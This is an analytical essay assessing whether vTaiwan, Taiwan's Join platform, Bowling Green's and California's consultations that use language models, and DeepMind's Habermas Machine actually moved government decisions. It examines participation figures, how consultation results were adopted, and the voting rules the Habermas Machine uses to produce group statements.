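Uber wrote in *Service Continues* that 10,000 drivers and more than 200 rental firms were affected, and complained that the ministry had left them out of its 60-day consultation. On 21 April about 5,000 drivers protested in Taipei. Hochen Tan, a former transport minister, wrote in the Taipei Times that the clause's unstated purpose was to exclude Uber and protect established taxi fleets. The public posted more than 7,000 comments on the draft, but the ministry did not back down. Its deputy minister told Uber to apply to become a taxi operator (Taipei Times, 2019).

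AmCham Taiwan's *Uber Stays in Taiwan, But at a Price* attributes the clause to pressure from the taxi trade before a presidential election that both main parties expected to be close. Tang gave Uber's executives a different reason, recorded in SayIt's *2019-04-10 Meeting with Amit Jain* (2019). Tang said taxi drivers did not mind Uber charging more at busy times, but could not compete with fares below the meter because the law barred them from discounting. Both explanations can be true. Tang also told the executives that their drivers could already work legally under the taxi category that came out of the 2015 consultation.

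Uber moved into that category on 1 December 2019 and began working with taxi fleets. It kept its app, upfront prices and surge pricing, but its fares rose to roughly those of a yellow taxi. According to AmCham Taiwan, 7,000 to 8,000 of Uber's 12,000 drivers had the necessary certificate in late November, but only 2,000 to 3,000 had the taxi plates they needed to work legally.

### Online alcohol sales

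The alcohol case looks more like a textbook deadlock. Taiwan's finance ministry decided in about 2011 to legalise online sales. It opened talks with alcohol merchants, e-commerce companies and social groups that feared children would be able to buy alcohol. Four years later, it still had no regulation.

In early March 2016, around 450 people began proposing and voting on solutions through vTaiwan. Within weeks they had recommended that only a handful of platforms and distributors be allowed to sell alcohol online, that buyers pay by credit card, and that they collect their orders from a convenience store, where staff could see who was buying. These terms were specific enough to write into law, and they addressed the objection about children.

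By late April the government had put the recommendations into a draft bill and sent it to parliament. Colin Megill, who co-founded Polis, told MIT Technology Review that the two sides had never had a chance to engage with each other's ideas, and that each proved willing to give the other what it wanted. If he is right, this was the kind of deadlock that better information can break. But Megill had a product to promote, and no published voting data supports his account the way Moats and Tseng's records do for the Uber case.

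The bill went no further because Tsai Ing-wen's administration, which took office that year, withdrew every bill awaiting parliament's approval. Observers attribute this to the new president's wish to distinguish her programme from her predecessor's, so the recommendations seem to have failed for reasons unrelated to their content.

The Uber points survived the same change of government, probably because a ministry could issue the new taxi rules itself, while the alcohol terms needed a vote in parliament.

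### The five questions

| Question | Uber | Online alcohol sales |
|---|---|---|
| Was a named decision stalled? | Partly. The ministry had ruled against Uber but could not make it comply. | Yes. The ministry had spent four years failing to write a regulation. |
| Did opposing sides accept the terms? | Both groups of voters did. Uber held out until 2019. | Apparently, though the evidence is thin. |
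| Did an authority adopt them? | Yes, in taxi rules from July 2016. | No. A draft bill reached parliament but never passed. |
| Did they last? | The new taxi category did. Legal status for private cars did not. | No. |
| Would the decision have moved anyway? | Some of it probably would have. | Perhaps not, given the long stalemate. |

The Uber case shows that an organisation may not accept what voters agree on. A large majority of participants endorsed fair rules for everyone, but Uber kept ignoring the rules that followed. Fines and the threat of exclusion, both from ordinary politics, eventually made the company change course. vTaiwan still helped create a legal category that Uber could operate under, which had some value because the obvious alternative was a ban.

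Whether the voters' terms lasted is also debatable. The first ratified point made private cars legal if an app dispatched them. But by the end of 2019, Uber drivers needed a taxi certificate and taxi plates, and had to work with a taxi fleet. A Taipei investor told AmCham Taiwan that Uber had only repackaged the old taxi business, and that only the colour of the car was different. Taxi firms got most of what they had asked for in 2015, while people who wanted to drive their own cars for a few hours a week got very little.

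The ministry's official mentioned at the August 2015 meeting that plans for higher-grade taxis were already under discussion, so a rule allowing higher-priced taxis booked by app might have appeared without Polis. The demand that ordinary taxis should not be undercut on price also sounds more like it came from the taxi industry than from the public.

The evidence that consultation moved a decision is stronger for alcohol than for Uber, because a draft appeared within two months, after four years of stalemate. But the outgoing government may also have been rushing to finish its work. Neither case passes all five tests. The Uber consultation contributed to a settlement, but other pressures enforced it. Participants in the alcohol consultation reached an agreement, which the next government discarded.

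### Twenty-six cases, 80% and 200,000 people

vTaiwan's supporters usually describe its record with two figures: 26 cases, of which 80% led to "decisive government action". Both come from vTaiwan's own website, where MIT Technology Review found them in August 2018. By December 2023 the site had raised the number of cases to "more than 28" and kept the 80%.

Eighty per cent of 26 is about 21 cases. vTaiwan does not define "decisive government action" on the page or list the cases that qualify. A new law would surely count, but so might a draft bill, a ministry's reply or a decision to do nothing. Whether the alcohol case counts, for example, depends on the definition. MIT Technology Review mentions alcohol regulations among vTaiwan's achievements but reports a few paragraphs later that the bill died. The European Democracy Hub lists online alcohol sales among the disputes vTaiwan has solved.

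The claim has also grown with repetition. Noveck, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, writes of "26 pieces of national legislation", although vTaiwan claimed only to have discussed 26 cases. The 80% is best read as the organisers' own estimate of how often officials did something afterwards, not how often a law passed, still less how often a deadlock was broken.

A few cases ended in legislation. vTaiwan says it helped pass the act that created Taiwan's fintech sandbox, which lets companies run small financial experiments that existing law does not cover. That is a firmer outcome than either of the cases above, but it is unclear how much of the act came from the consultation. The subject was also easier than taxi regulation. Tang described vTaiwan's typical issue as something new with only a handful of early adopters, and such issues have fewer entrenched opponents.

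Sources also disagree about what a third number, 200,000, counts. MIT Technology Review and Noveck say 200,000 people had taken part, and the Computational Democracy Project gives "200,000+" as the size of the whole exercise. But Democracy Technologies and People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* both say vTaiwan's mailing list had 200,000 people by 2020.

It is much more plausible that the 200,000 figure refers to the mailing list. For 200,000 people to have taken part in 26 cases, the average case would have needed about 7,700 participants, more than four times the number who voted on Uber and 17 times the number who discussed alcohol. Even if every case had been as big as Uber, with no one taking part twice, the total would be about 45,000. The 2018 article appeared before the list's reported date of 2020, so the figure may originally have counted something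 else, such as website visitors, but the known cases don't support reading it as a count of people who deliberated.

### Decline after 2018

vTaiwan's position in government was still weak in 2018. Karen Yu, a legislator from the ruling party, said it was "not a huge priority" and had at times come "close to death". Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped to set it up, called it "a tiger without teeth" because officials could ignore it. Parliament was about to consider a digital communications bill that would have obliged the government to support open consultation on digital issues, but it was unclear how much influence the results would have.

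Hsu later said that vTaiwan had not handled any major decision since 2018, and that legislators didn't take it seriously because the government still had no duty to adopt its recommendations. vTaiwan dates its active period from 2015 to 2019 and gives another reason for the decline. As more contributors took government jobs, the project lost both volunteers and the officials who had acted as its counterparts. Success may have contributed, since Tang and others could pursue the same aims from inside the government.

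The workload also mattered. In March 2024 a volunteer on a g0v (2024) chat channel found a draft passage about vTaiwan in *Plurality*, a book that Tang co-wrote. The passage said all parties had generally seen the consultations as successful, but also noted that they required intensive effort and that the government had no mandate to respond. The volunteer asked whether the group should offer corrections.

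The choice of subjects also limited vTaiwan's public importance. Tsai Ing-wen's administration used it only for the digital economy, reasoning that people who cared about such issues were comfortable discussing them online. Chia-liang Kao, a co-founder of g0v, thought the government should have tried it on pension and labour reform, where it could have earned wider credibility. The European Democracy Hub doubts that this would have worked, and sees no technical solution for conflicts rooted in ideology and party. vTaiwan's record doesn't show who is right, because the government never tried it on those reforms.

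A project funded by OpenAI revived the community in July 2023, when vTaiwan worked with Chatham House, a British policy institute, on public input into AI. By 2025 it was a volunteer group without direct government support. It had five to seven active contributors and drew about 50 people to each event, most of them well educated and aged 20 to 40.

vTaiwan has become a place to test tools. It still uses Polis to map opinions, then uses language models to summarise how the opinion groups differ, and participants vote on whether the summaries are accurate. In one experiment, at an event on Taiwan's fraud law, volunteers used AI to remove emotional wording from participants' statements. The software replaced the Chinese word 車手, which can mean a driver or someone who withdraws cash for a fraud gang, with "Basic labor of the fraud gangsters". This confused people who had understood the original.

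This work has some indirect influence. Parliament had already passed the fraud law when vTaiwan held its event in December 2024, so there was no deadlock to break. Peter Cui, who coordinates the programme, says some of the group's feedback on AI appears in the National Human Rights Commission's recommendations for a draft law. He acknowledges that vTaiwan has no figures for how many policies it has directly shaped. The notes of a weekly meeting, vTaiwan's *20260318 小松* (2026), list three participants and work that includes a new website, a grant application and cooperation with Taiwan's internet registry.

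### Join, the government's own platform

In 2025 vTaiwan's volunteers took their proposals on fraud to the government by filing a petition on Join, as any citizen could. Join, which the government launched in 2015, hosts petitions, comments on draft regulations and debates that use Polis. Tang described it as much the same process as vTaiwan, with senior civil servants instead of volunteers. By August 2018 it had nearly five million users in a country of 23 million, and they were older and less technically minded than vTaiwan's.

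Its main advantage is that the responsible agencies must reply point by point to any petition that collects 5,000 signatures and explain why they accept or reject the proposal. Of 13,853 proposals submitted by June 2022, 289 reached that threshold, or about 2%. One of these came from a group of businesswomen who wanted to sell menstrual cups, which Taiwan had banned for years. The Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that they gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks and that the authorities approved the proposal in March 2017.

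The rule requires the government to respond, but not to change its mind. The 7,000 comments on the Uber clause also came through Join. Tang assured Uber's executives that the ministry had read the comments and needed to clarify some confusing wording. The ministry then went ahead with hourly and daily charging, and Uber (2019) protested that officials had found nothing in the comments worth considering.

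Join's best-known use of Polis began with a petition to cane people convicted of drunk driving, sexual assault or child abuse. More than 10,000 people voted, and they fell into three camps: supporters of caning, opponents, and people who thought caning too light a punishment. The statements all three accepted were about prevention and didn't mention caning. By August 2018 officials were considering alcohol locks, which stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking, and the confiscation of drunk drivers' cars.

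MIT Technology Review took this to mean that people had realised caning was the wrong question. That may be true of some of them, and the debate did produce practical ideas that a yes-or-no petition would not have. But Polis would have given a similar result even if nobody had reconsidered anything. No statement for or against caning could have ranked first, because at least one camp would have rejected it. Someone who wanted drunk drivers caned could vote for alcohol locks without changing their mind about caning.

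## City and state consultations that summarise comments with language models

When Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents about its future in 2025, they submitted 3,940 ideas. That was too many to compare easily by hand, so the organisers used a language model to sort them and draft a report. California's state government has used language models in a similar way in three consultations since February 2025.

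The organisers of these consultations asked what people wanted on subjects ranging from sidewalks to AI. None of the consultations began with a stalled decision, but they are still useful evidence on the narrower question of whether officials act on a summary that a language model helped to write.

### How the software turns comments into a report

Bowling Green used Sensemaker, an open-source tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. Residents wrote and voted on ideas in Polis. Sensemaker then used Google's Gemini language model to sort the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics, summarise them and produce an initial report, according to Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI*.

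Suppose 40 residents write about flooding. The model first identifies flooding as a topic, then classifies comments such as "stop building on the floodplain" under drainage, housing or both. Next, the software attaches the vote totals to each comment, which is the most dependable step because it only involves counting. The model then drafts a summary, such as "residents want better drainage before any new building", and links each claim to the comments it is based on.

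Links to the original comments let a reader check whether they support a claim in the summary, but finding what the model left out requires reading comments the summary doesn't cite. A subtler problem is that merging similar comments can hide differences in support between them. If 90% of voters want more sidewalks but only 55% would pay a higher property tax for them, a summary might accurately report strong support for sidewalks but omit the weaker support for the tax, which matters most to a council setting its budget.

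Google Cloud reports that the software saved an average of 28 days of work, but does not report how often it misfiled or misrepresented a comment. California has published more about its checks. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* describes how staff analysed 2,477 comments on making government more efficient. They planned to extract every proposed solution and count how often each came up. But the comments were long and full of context, acronyms and overlapping ideas, and the model could not turn them into items that matched well enough to count.

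The staff settled for sorting comments by theme. Researchers first categorised a random sample by hand and drew up a list of 10 themes and 65 subthemes. The model labelled the rest. Data engineers compared its labels with the researchers' labels, made random checks and looked for themes that it applied too often. Most comments received four subthemes or fewer, but the model sometimes assigned all 65 to a comment it could not place. In response, the staff wrote fuller definitions and more detailed instructions for the model, and they labelled the last difficult cases themselves.

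The office had two sets of labels and could have compared them to calculate an error rate, but its account doesn't include one. The change of plan probably affected the result more than any labelling errors did. The office had set out to learn which solutions employees agreed on, but a list of themes only shows what they wrote about.

The closest comparison outside the United States is vTaiwan, whose participants vote on the accuracy of its AI summaries. Neither Google Cloud nor the California office describes such a check. It would be easy to add, and commenters are well placed to notice when a summary misrepresents what they wrote.

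### What Bowling Green agreed on

Warren County, which includes Bowling Green, expects its population to grow from 143,000 to 233,000 by 2050. Its chief executive, Doug Gorman, wanted residents' views on how to manage that growth, but complained that a traditional town hall might attract eight people. The month-long online consultation, *What Could BG Be?*, drew 7,890 participants, who cast more than a million votes. Google Cloud puts the turnout at "more than 7,700", or about one in ten of the city's residents.

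On average, each participant voted on about 130 ideas and each idea received about 250 votes. That is plenty for a rough estimate of an idea's popularity. But about 97% of the voting table was empty, so Polis had much less data for sorting people into opinion groups.

Gorman found the level of agreement striking, as well over half the ideas won more than 80% support. In an analysis last updated in April 2026, BG2050 (2026), the county's long-range planning project, used a "Consensus Index" to rate how evenly support or opposition was spread across groups of voters, and to sort clusters of ideas into broad support, shared opposition and polarisation.

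| Subject | Broad support | Mixed or negative reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Better-paid jobs, apprenticeships, help for small businesses | Branding the city an "AI capital", more billboards along the interstate |
| Housing | Starter homes, housing for older people, building on vacant lots | Rent regulation, mandates, high-rise towers |
| Transport | Sidewalks, safer crossings, better buses, passenger rail to Nashville | Large bypasses, moving the airport, self-driving infrastructure |
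| Utilities | Sewers and drainage before new development, solar power | Fluoride, nuclear energy, some surveillance tools |

Agreement often weakened when a proposal specified who would pay or who would have to comply. Residents broadly wanted affordable housing but were divided over rent regulation and taxes to provide it. They liked bike lanes, but less if the lanes required large tax increases or took space from cars. They preferred incentives for clean energy to universal mandates.

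This is still useful to planners, who now know that residents want sewers built before subdivisions. It would help much less in a deadlock over housing, because the parties usually agree that homes should be affordable but disagree about the policies in the right-hand column.

### From the votes to the 2027 plan

The results are due to feed into a comprehensive plan for Warren County in 2027, which will guide later decisions on zoning and public investment. The April analysis, an intermediate step, combined the Polis votes and Sensemaker's output with proposals from BG2050's own leadership groups and sorted everything into the planning commission's existing categories. It acknowledges that this took interpretation. A committee drawn partly from the leadership groups is reviewing the analysis, and the next phase will set the plan's vision and goals.

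A resident's vote therefore passes through a language model, a planning analysis and a committee before it can influence the plan. BG2050 presents its analysis as a starting point to inform the committees' deliberation, not replace it, so they are free to depart from the analysis. Someone must then carry out the plan, for example by rezoning land or funding a sidewalk.

The clearest action so far concerns the riverfront. Gorman told Google Cloud that redevelopment there was a clear priority for residents, and that the county had used the consultation data to open talks with the federal government about funding. Those talks may not lead to a grant, and his account appears in marketing for the model that wrote the report. Google Cloud also cites a survey in which 83% of residents expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan. That is encouraging, but the plan had not been written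 when they were surveyed.

Bowling Green had used Polis once before, in 2018. That conversation is a better test of whether Polis affects policy than the current one, because any effect would have appeared in the city's policies by now, but Google Cloud's account does not mention it. A match between the 2027 plan and the 2025 votes will prove little by itself, since planners would probably favour sidewalks and drainage anyway. A provision that residents supported and planners had previously neglected or opposed would be stronger evidence.

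### An opinion map of 435 congressional districts

Jigsaw has since tried to use the approach nationwide. *We the People*, its project with the pollster Scott Rasmussen of the Napolitan Institute, was designed to gather views from all 435 congressional districts before the country's 250th anniversary in July 2026 (Berkness, 2025, *AI-Powered Polling Project Seeks to Map American Voices Before 250th Anniversary*).

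Participants first answer a broad, open question, and the software writes a follow-up based on their answer. They then read what others said. Finally, the organisers map the opinions and ask participants whether the map matches what they expected. The follow-up questions should draw out reasons that don't fit in a short Polis statement. Comparing the map with their expectations might correct participants' exaggerated ideas of how extreme their opponents are.

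Rasmussen and Jigsaw's chief executive, Yasmin Green, hope to find common ground among Americans. Any such agreement probably would not extend to guns or immigration. Berkness wrote before the national results and reports no findings on either subject, but Bowling Green gives some reason for caution. Voters in every district may want safe neighbourhoods and an orderly border yet still disagree about which guns to ban or which immigrants may stay, and Congress is stuck on these more specific questions.

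Legislators may not see even a firm finding. Few state legislators opened the dashboard that Kalla and Porter offered them, though it looked like something they would want. The same could happen with a map organised by congressional district, which also looks like something a representative would want.

### Recovery from the Los Angeles fires

California's programme, Engaged California, is closer to government decision-makers because the state runs it. The Office of Data and Innovation launched it in February 2025 and first used it to consult survivors of the previous month's Los Angeles fires.

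The state invited more than 3,000 people affected by the fires, and more than 900 took part. Participants submitted 1,289 comments in the first phase, according to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*. A group of policy specialists, disaster-relief experts and community leaders then used generative AI to turn the comments into 19 policy options, which residents discussed and voted on.

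The AI had more influence in Los Angeles than in Bowling Green, where people voted on one another's own words before Sensemaker summarised anything. In Los Angeles, the software helped write the options put to the vote, so an idea that the experts or the model overlooked never reached the ballot, and the final results would not show that it was missing.

Residents cast 3,977 votes, or about 209 for each option. Five priorities came out on top, with average support of between 82% and 92%:

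- burying power lines and making electrical equipment safer
- improving water systems for firefighting
- strengthening emergency communications
- creating a catalogue of financial help
- assigning dedicated staff to help with building permits

Survivors of the two main fires ranked their top needs the same way, but the two areas had no obvious dispute with each other over power lines or water pressure.

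In *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*, the Office of Data and Innovation says that agencies and utilities have begun responding with concrete actions in every priority area. Many of these actions are valuable, but they are hard to trace to the vote. In March 2025, the month residents began commenting, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up the burying of power lines. Crews finished clearing debris within six months of the fires, before the consultation ended in August. Residents had asked for a catalogue of financial support programmes. The response lists $3 billion in federal assistance and loans and more than $100 million in mortgage relief, which are worth far more than a catalogue but don't meet that request.

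Officials were also receiving advice from other sources. Los Angeles County (2026) records that a commission of 20 experts and community leaders, supported by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, recommended 59 recovery actions in June 2025. Nicchitta (2026), in *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations*, reports that the county's supervisors accepted an outside review of emergency alerts in September 2025 and told several departments to follow it up. An official who improved the alert system afterwards might have been responding to the review, the residents or both.

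Measures for renters are the best candidate for an action traceable to the comments. Engaged California says that renters asked not to be left out, and points to direct rental assistance and a review of protections against price gouging. Even for these measures, it cites no date or official decision that connects them to the comments.

### Ideas from state employees

In July 2025, Newsom ordered state agencies to become more efficient and told the Office of Data and Innovation to ask the workforce for ideas. Over ten weeks, 1,469 people took part, about 0.6% of the state's 247,000 employees. *"Engaged California" Deliberative Democracy Survey Results* (2026), published by ACSS, an association that represents some of those employees, counts 2,627 ideas. Recruitment, hiring and retention drew the most ideas, followed by process improvement.

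The office announced the results in *State employees share ideas on making California government more efficient* (2026). It presented as part of the response the Governor's Innovation Fellows, a programme in which selected employees work on improving services, but the programme began in July 2025, before employees had finished giving their views. A new network for staff who want to try different ways of working is more plausibly a response, because the office says the consultation showed the need for it.

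In *Turning Engaged California ideas into future state projects*, Thai, Vang and Yan, three of the fellows, found that the state had no shared way to review employees' ideas, which made them hard to compare or connect to future work. They designed a framework that weighs an idea's value to the public against how ready it is and how much effort it would take, but doesn't make final decisions. The fellows are now using it with the Department of General Services to update documents for small businesses and firms owned by disabled veterans that work with the state.

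That project is modest, but its origin is documented. Larger measures are harder to attribute. In August 2026, for example, the California Governor's Office (2026) announced a partnership with Anthropic to provide Claude to state employees, among other efficiencies under the July 2025 order. The consultation also came from that order, but this shared origin doesn't mean that one led to the other.

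### The statewide round on AI

The third consultation was the first open to every Californian. It asked how AI was affecting people's work and the economy, and what the government should do about it. A questionnaire ran from 7 May to 2 July 2026. Live small-group discussions followed, and the state chose the participants by lottery from volunteers. More than 2,700 people contributed in all, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*.

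The programme's director, Jeffery Marino, had promised hard choices. In *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), an opinion article in the Miami Herald, he and Micah Weinberg of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked whether California should protect existing jobs or speed up retraining, and whether it should tax the AI industry or protect the state's lead.

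Newsom announced the results on 13 October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for the safe use of AI. None of these settles either of Marino's choices, and none is specifically about work, the subject of the questionnaire. Legislators could endorse all three whether they supported or opposed a tax on AI companies.

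The state has acted on some of these concerns, but mostly before it published the report. Newsom signed seven bills on data centres on 21 September (Ortiz, 2026, *Newsom clamps down on California data centers*). He may have known what participants were writing, since staff could search the comments as they arrived. But voters were already turning against the data-centre industry, which gave him a reason to sign regardless of what the consultation found. SB 53, the state's main law on the transparency of advanced AI, became law before the round opened. According to the October announcement, the recommendations will help guide future policy, but two months is too short a time to judge whether they will.

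### Friendly reviews and a new law

Much of the praise for Engaged California comes from people who helped to build it. In *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, Weinberg (2025) judged that the Los Angeles pilot showed how public input "translates directly into coordinated action". In his article with Marino, he discloses that he helped to design the programme. The state's announcement of the Los Angeles results quotes Audrey Tang, who advises the project, and representatives of Carnegie and the Berggruen Institute, both of which the programme lists among its partners and advisers.

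They may still be right despite their involvement, and Weinberg in particular is frank about the pilot's limits. He writes that brief, text-based exercises like this one are generally not enough to resolve complex trade-offs. This is in tension with the later article, which says that fire survivors "made trade-offs". Weinberg also wants independent evaluation and a public record of how officials respond to each recommendation. The state has released the raw data for independent analysis, according to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*.

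AB 2103, a law enacted in September 2026, will require some of the record-keeping that Weinberg asked for. It makes Engaged California a permanent programme in January 2027 (CalMatters, 2026). The Office of Data and Innovation must report each year on the problem it consulted people about, what they recommended, whether anyone implemented the recommendations and whether the problem improved. Outside organisations that help fund the programme may not choose topics or take part. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, *AB 2103* (2026), recorded no opposition and unanimous votes in two committees.

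AB 2103 requires agencies to help with outreach and supply data, but they do not have to adopt a recommendation or even answer it. On Taiwan's Join platform, by contrast, agencies must answer any petition that gathers enough signatures. AB 2103 also does not guarantee that any consultation will happen, because each one needs money from the legislature, a state body willing to pay for it, or a declared emergency.

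However, it lets legislative leaders choose topics, provided each defines a clear problem the state could reasonably act on. A stalled bill could meet that test, and the Speaker of the Assembly could put one to the public. The annual reports would then have to record whether anyone had implemented the result, but not whether the bill would have passed anyway.

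## How the Habermas Machine writes statements that opposed groups accept

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator, a language-model system that reads the views of a divided group and drafts a new statement meant to be acceptable to every member. The software in Bowling Green, by contrast, summarised ideas that residents had already written and voted on. Google DeepMind named the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public reasoning. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), a paper in the journal *Science*, describes the system and experiments with it involving 5,734 people in the UK.

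### From private opinions to a group statement

A session begins with a yes-or-no question, such as whether voting should be compulsory. Each member of a group, usually of five people, privately records how far they agree and writes three to ten sentences explaining why. The members never speak to one another. The system works like a mediator who moves between parties in separate rooms.

The system uses two language models, according to *Habermas Machine*, an independent online explainer of the paper and its supplement. Both started as versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. The larger one takes the question and all the opinions and generates 16 candidate statements. The smaller one, called the reward model, predicts how each member would rank them. It takes the question, one member's opinion and one candidate, and produces a score.

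The scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If s(A) and s(B) are a member's scores for statements A and B, then:

chance that the member prefers A = e^s(A) ÷ (e^s(A) + e^s(B))

A score of 2 for A and 1 for B means a chance of about 73% that the member prefers A. The system then uses only the order of the scores to rank the 16 candidate statements for each member. It treats these rankings as ballots and picks the winner with a voting rule called the Schulze method.

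The machine runs this simulated election four times, with new candidates each time, to produce four finalists. The members then rank the finalists themselves, and the Schulze method determines the winner from their rankings.

Each member then writes a private critique of the winning statement. The larger model uses the critiques, the original opinions and the statement to write revised candidates, which go through the same two kinds of election. Finally, the members choose between the first winner and the revised one, and record their own position on the question again. All this takes about 15 minutes.

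In an earlier version from 2022, the researchers combined predicted levels of approval instead of rankings. They tested several formulas, from one that weighted everyone equally to one that counted only the most dissatisfied member. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues explain that with this approach, one person's strong approval may not be comparable to another's, and participants can gain influence by exaggerating. Rankings avoid the comparison and leave less room for exaggeration.

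The larger model went through three rounds of training, each with new participants and about 5,000 statements, and learned only from statements that people had rated above five out of seven for quality. The reward model learned from participants' rankings of four statements at a time. When the researchers tested the system with parts removed, the simulated election had the largest effect on how strongly people endorsed the result.

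The explainer describes one session, on compulsory voting, that the researchers used to compare versions of the system. The first winning statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsion but mainly opposed it. It also proposed that the government try to raise turnout by other means, which none of the five participants had suggested. By the end, four of them agreed that the government should not fine people for not voting. The fifth still disagreed, and had dropped out before the group chose its revised statement. Agreement among four out of five is a good result in an experiment, but it may not be enough in a political deadlock, where the fifth person may hold a veto.

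### Five voters and three statements

The Schulze method compares statements two at a time. If one statement beats every other, it wins. Sometimes no statement does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, judging each chain by its narrowest win. With three statements, this amounts to ignoring the narrowest of the three wins.

An invented example shows how the rule affects minorities. Five people are discussing a cycle lane. Statement S1 is to build the lane and remove all the parking, S2 is to build it but keep loading bays for shops, and S3 is to leave the street as it is. Three people rank the statements S1, S2, S3, and the other two rank them S3, S2, S1.

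| Pairing | Original ballots | One S1 supporter puts S2 first |
|---|---|---|
| S1 against S2 | S1 wins 3–2 | S2 wins 3–2 |
| S1 against S3 | S1 wins 3–2 | S1 wins 3–2 |
| S2 against S3 | S2 wins 3–2 | S2 wins 3–2 |

On the original ballots, S1 wins even though two of the five members rank it last and nobody ranks S2 last. A bare majority that votes together always decides the winner. But if one of the three majority members moves S2 to the top of their ballot, S2 beats both S1 and S3. That member doesn't have to adopt the minority's view, and still prefers S1 to S3.

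Critiques give the minority a way to bring about such a change. The two opponents might write that they would accept the lane if shops could still take deliveries. The other members never see this critique, but it can lead the model to write a better version of S2, which someone who had not thought about deliveries may prefer. Without critiques, the minority can influence the result only through its first opinions and its ballots.

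Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that a majoritarian rule may be the wrong tool for finding common ground. They prefer the proportional veto core, an idea from the mathematical study of voting that lets groups of any size block the statements they like least. A coalition can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it:

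share of alternatives they all prefer > 1 − coalition's share of the voters

The two opponents of the cycle lane make up 40% of the group, so they can block S1 if they prefer more than 60% of the statements to it. They prefer two of the three, or 67%, so they can block it. The majority needs to prefer more than 40% of the statements to S3, and can block it in the same way. Nobody can block S2, because each side prefers only one of the three statements to it. Under this rule, S2 wins on the original ballots.

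DeepMind's researchers chose the Schulze method because a language model tends to write many near-copies of the same statement, and under this method exact equivalents do not split the vote. Chooi and colleagues reply with a case in which the model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, it wins under the Schulze method, whereas a proportional veto would let the minority block it.

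They also compared voting rules using statements and preferences that ChatGPT generated for a range of imaginary people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a sizeable minority would have blocked. A language model asked to write a common-ground statement directly did well, but did much worse when it was poorly matched to the population. Because no real voters took part, the results show that these failures can happen but don't measure how often.

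### The comparison with human mediators

When Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators, participants preferred its statements 56% of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased.

The advantage is modest, and the human competition was not strong. According to the explainer, the mediators were untrained and came from the same pool as the participants. They wrote a statement from the opinions but could not revise it after critiques, which is a serious handicap. In the machine's own sessions, revised statements won more approval than first drafts, even after the researchers allowed for participants' extra time and effort. A human mediator might have gained as much from revising, and a professional would also have asked questions before writing.

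The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that the machine could write a somewhat more popular first draft than an amateur. The machine's speed may matter more in practice, since it needed seconds and the humans needed several minutes. The researchers emphasized saving time, treating people fairly and reaching larger groups more than beating human mediators.

### How far people moved

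The machine's mediation increased agreement within groups by about eight percentage points. The share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, so more than 60% were still divided at the end. Unanimity could rise more than agreement because, in a group of five, one person changing their mind can turn a 4–1 split into unanimity.

In a control condition, people read one another's opinions without receiving a group statement, and agreement did not rise. Hearing the other side was not enough to bring people closer together here, though supporters of deliberation often hope it will be. The result is also relevant to Polis, whose participants read and vote on one another's statements but have no common draft to consider.

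According to the explainer, human mediators increased agreement by about as much as the machine did. People seem to have moved closer together because the statement was written for the whole group, whether a person or the machine wrote it.

Participants might also have changed their views because they felt pressure to conform. In surveys after the sessions, they almost never reported unwanted pressure and usually felt they had influenced the outcome. The researchers also found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and how people's views changed. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the participants had little to lose by giving way. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes were real. The researchers recorded the changes in view at the end of each session, so some may have faded afterwards.

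### How much weight the minority received

To measure the minority's influence, the researchers converted each opinion and statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then modelled each winning statement as a weighted mixture of the members' opinions and added up the weights of the minority's opinions. The total was 0.29 for the first statements and 0.36 for those written after critiques.

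In a divided group of five, the minority is one or two people, or 20% to 40% of the group. The researchers judged the first weight to be roughly proportional to the minority's size and the second to be more than proportional. Minorities therefore did better than the Schulze method guarantees, probably because the model writes every candidate statement as an attempt at common ground, so even the majority's favourite usually contains some concessions.

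But these are averages, as Chooi and colleagues point out, and a particular minority could still have no influence. Similarity of meaning is also an imperfect measure of influence, because a statement can describe an objection at length, and so resemble the objector's opinion, before rejecting it. Conveners should not expect the same results from every chatbot. Enríquez and colleagues note that language models' summaries often under-represent minority views, and most of these models have not had the Habermas Machine's training.

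### Prisons, asylum and Brexit

Most of the participants came from convenience samples, so the researchers repeated the exercise as a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population demographically. These participants still deliberated in small groups and through the machine, without the expert hearings and face-to-face discussion of an ordinary assembly.

Views moved on questions about prisons and asylum, but not on Brexit. Where views moved, separate groups tended to shift in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Either better arguments or some common tendency in the machine's drafts could have caused the shift.

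This result is impressive because prisons and asylum are contentious topics. Brexit is closer to the kind of dispute that deadlocks a legislature, and people had been hearing the arguments for years. At a talk reported in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler said that deeply entrenched issues had remained largely unaffected. Brexit is only one topic, and so is thin evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that a well-written statement helps most where people have not yet taken sides.

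At the same event, José Luis Martí of Pompeu Fabra University asked whether the system helps people reason their way to agreement or only polishes existing agreement. Tessler conceded that the process was "minimally deliberative". In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández examines the idea of deliberation assumed in the system's design.

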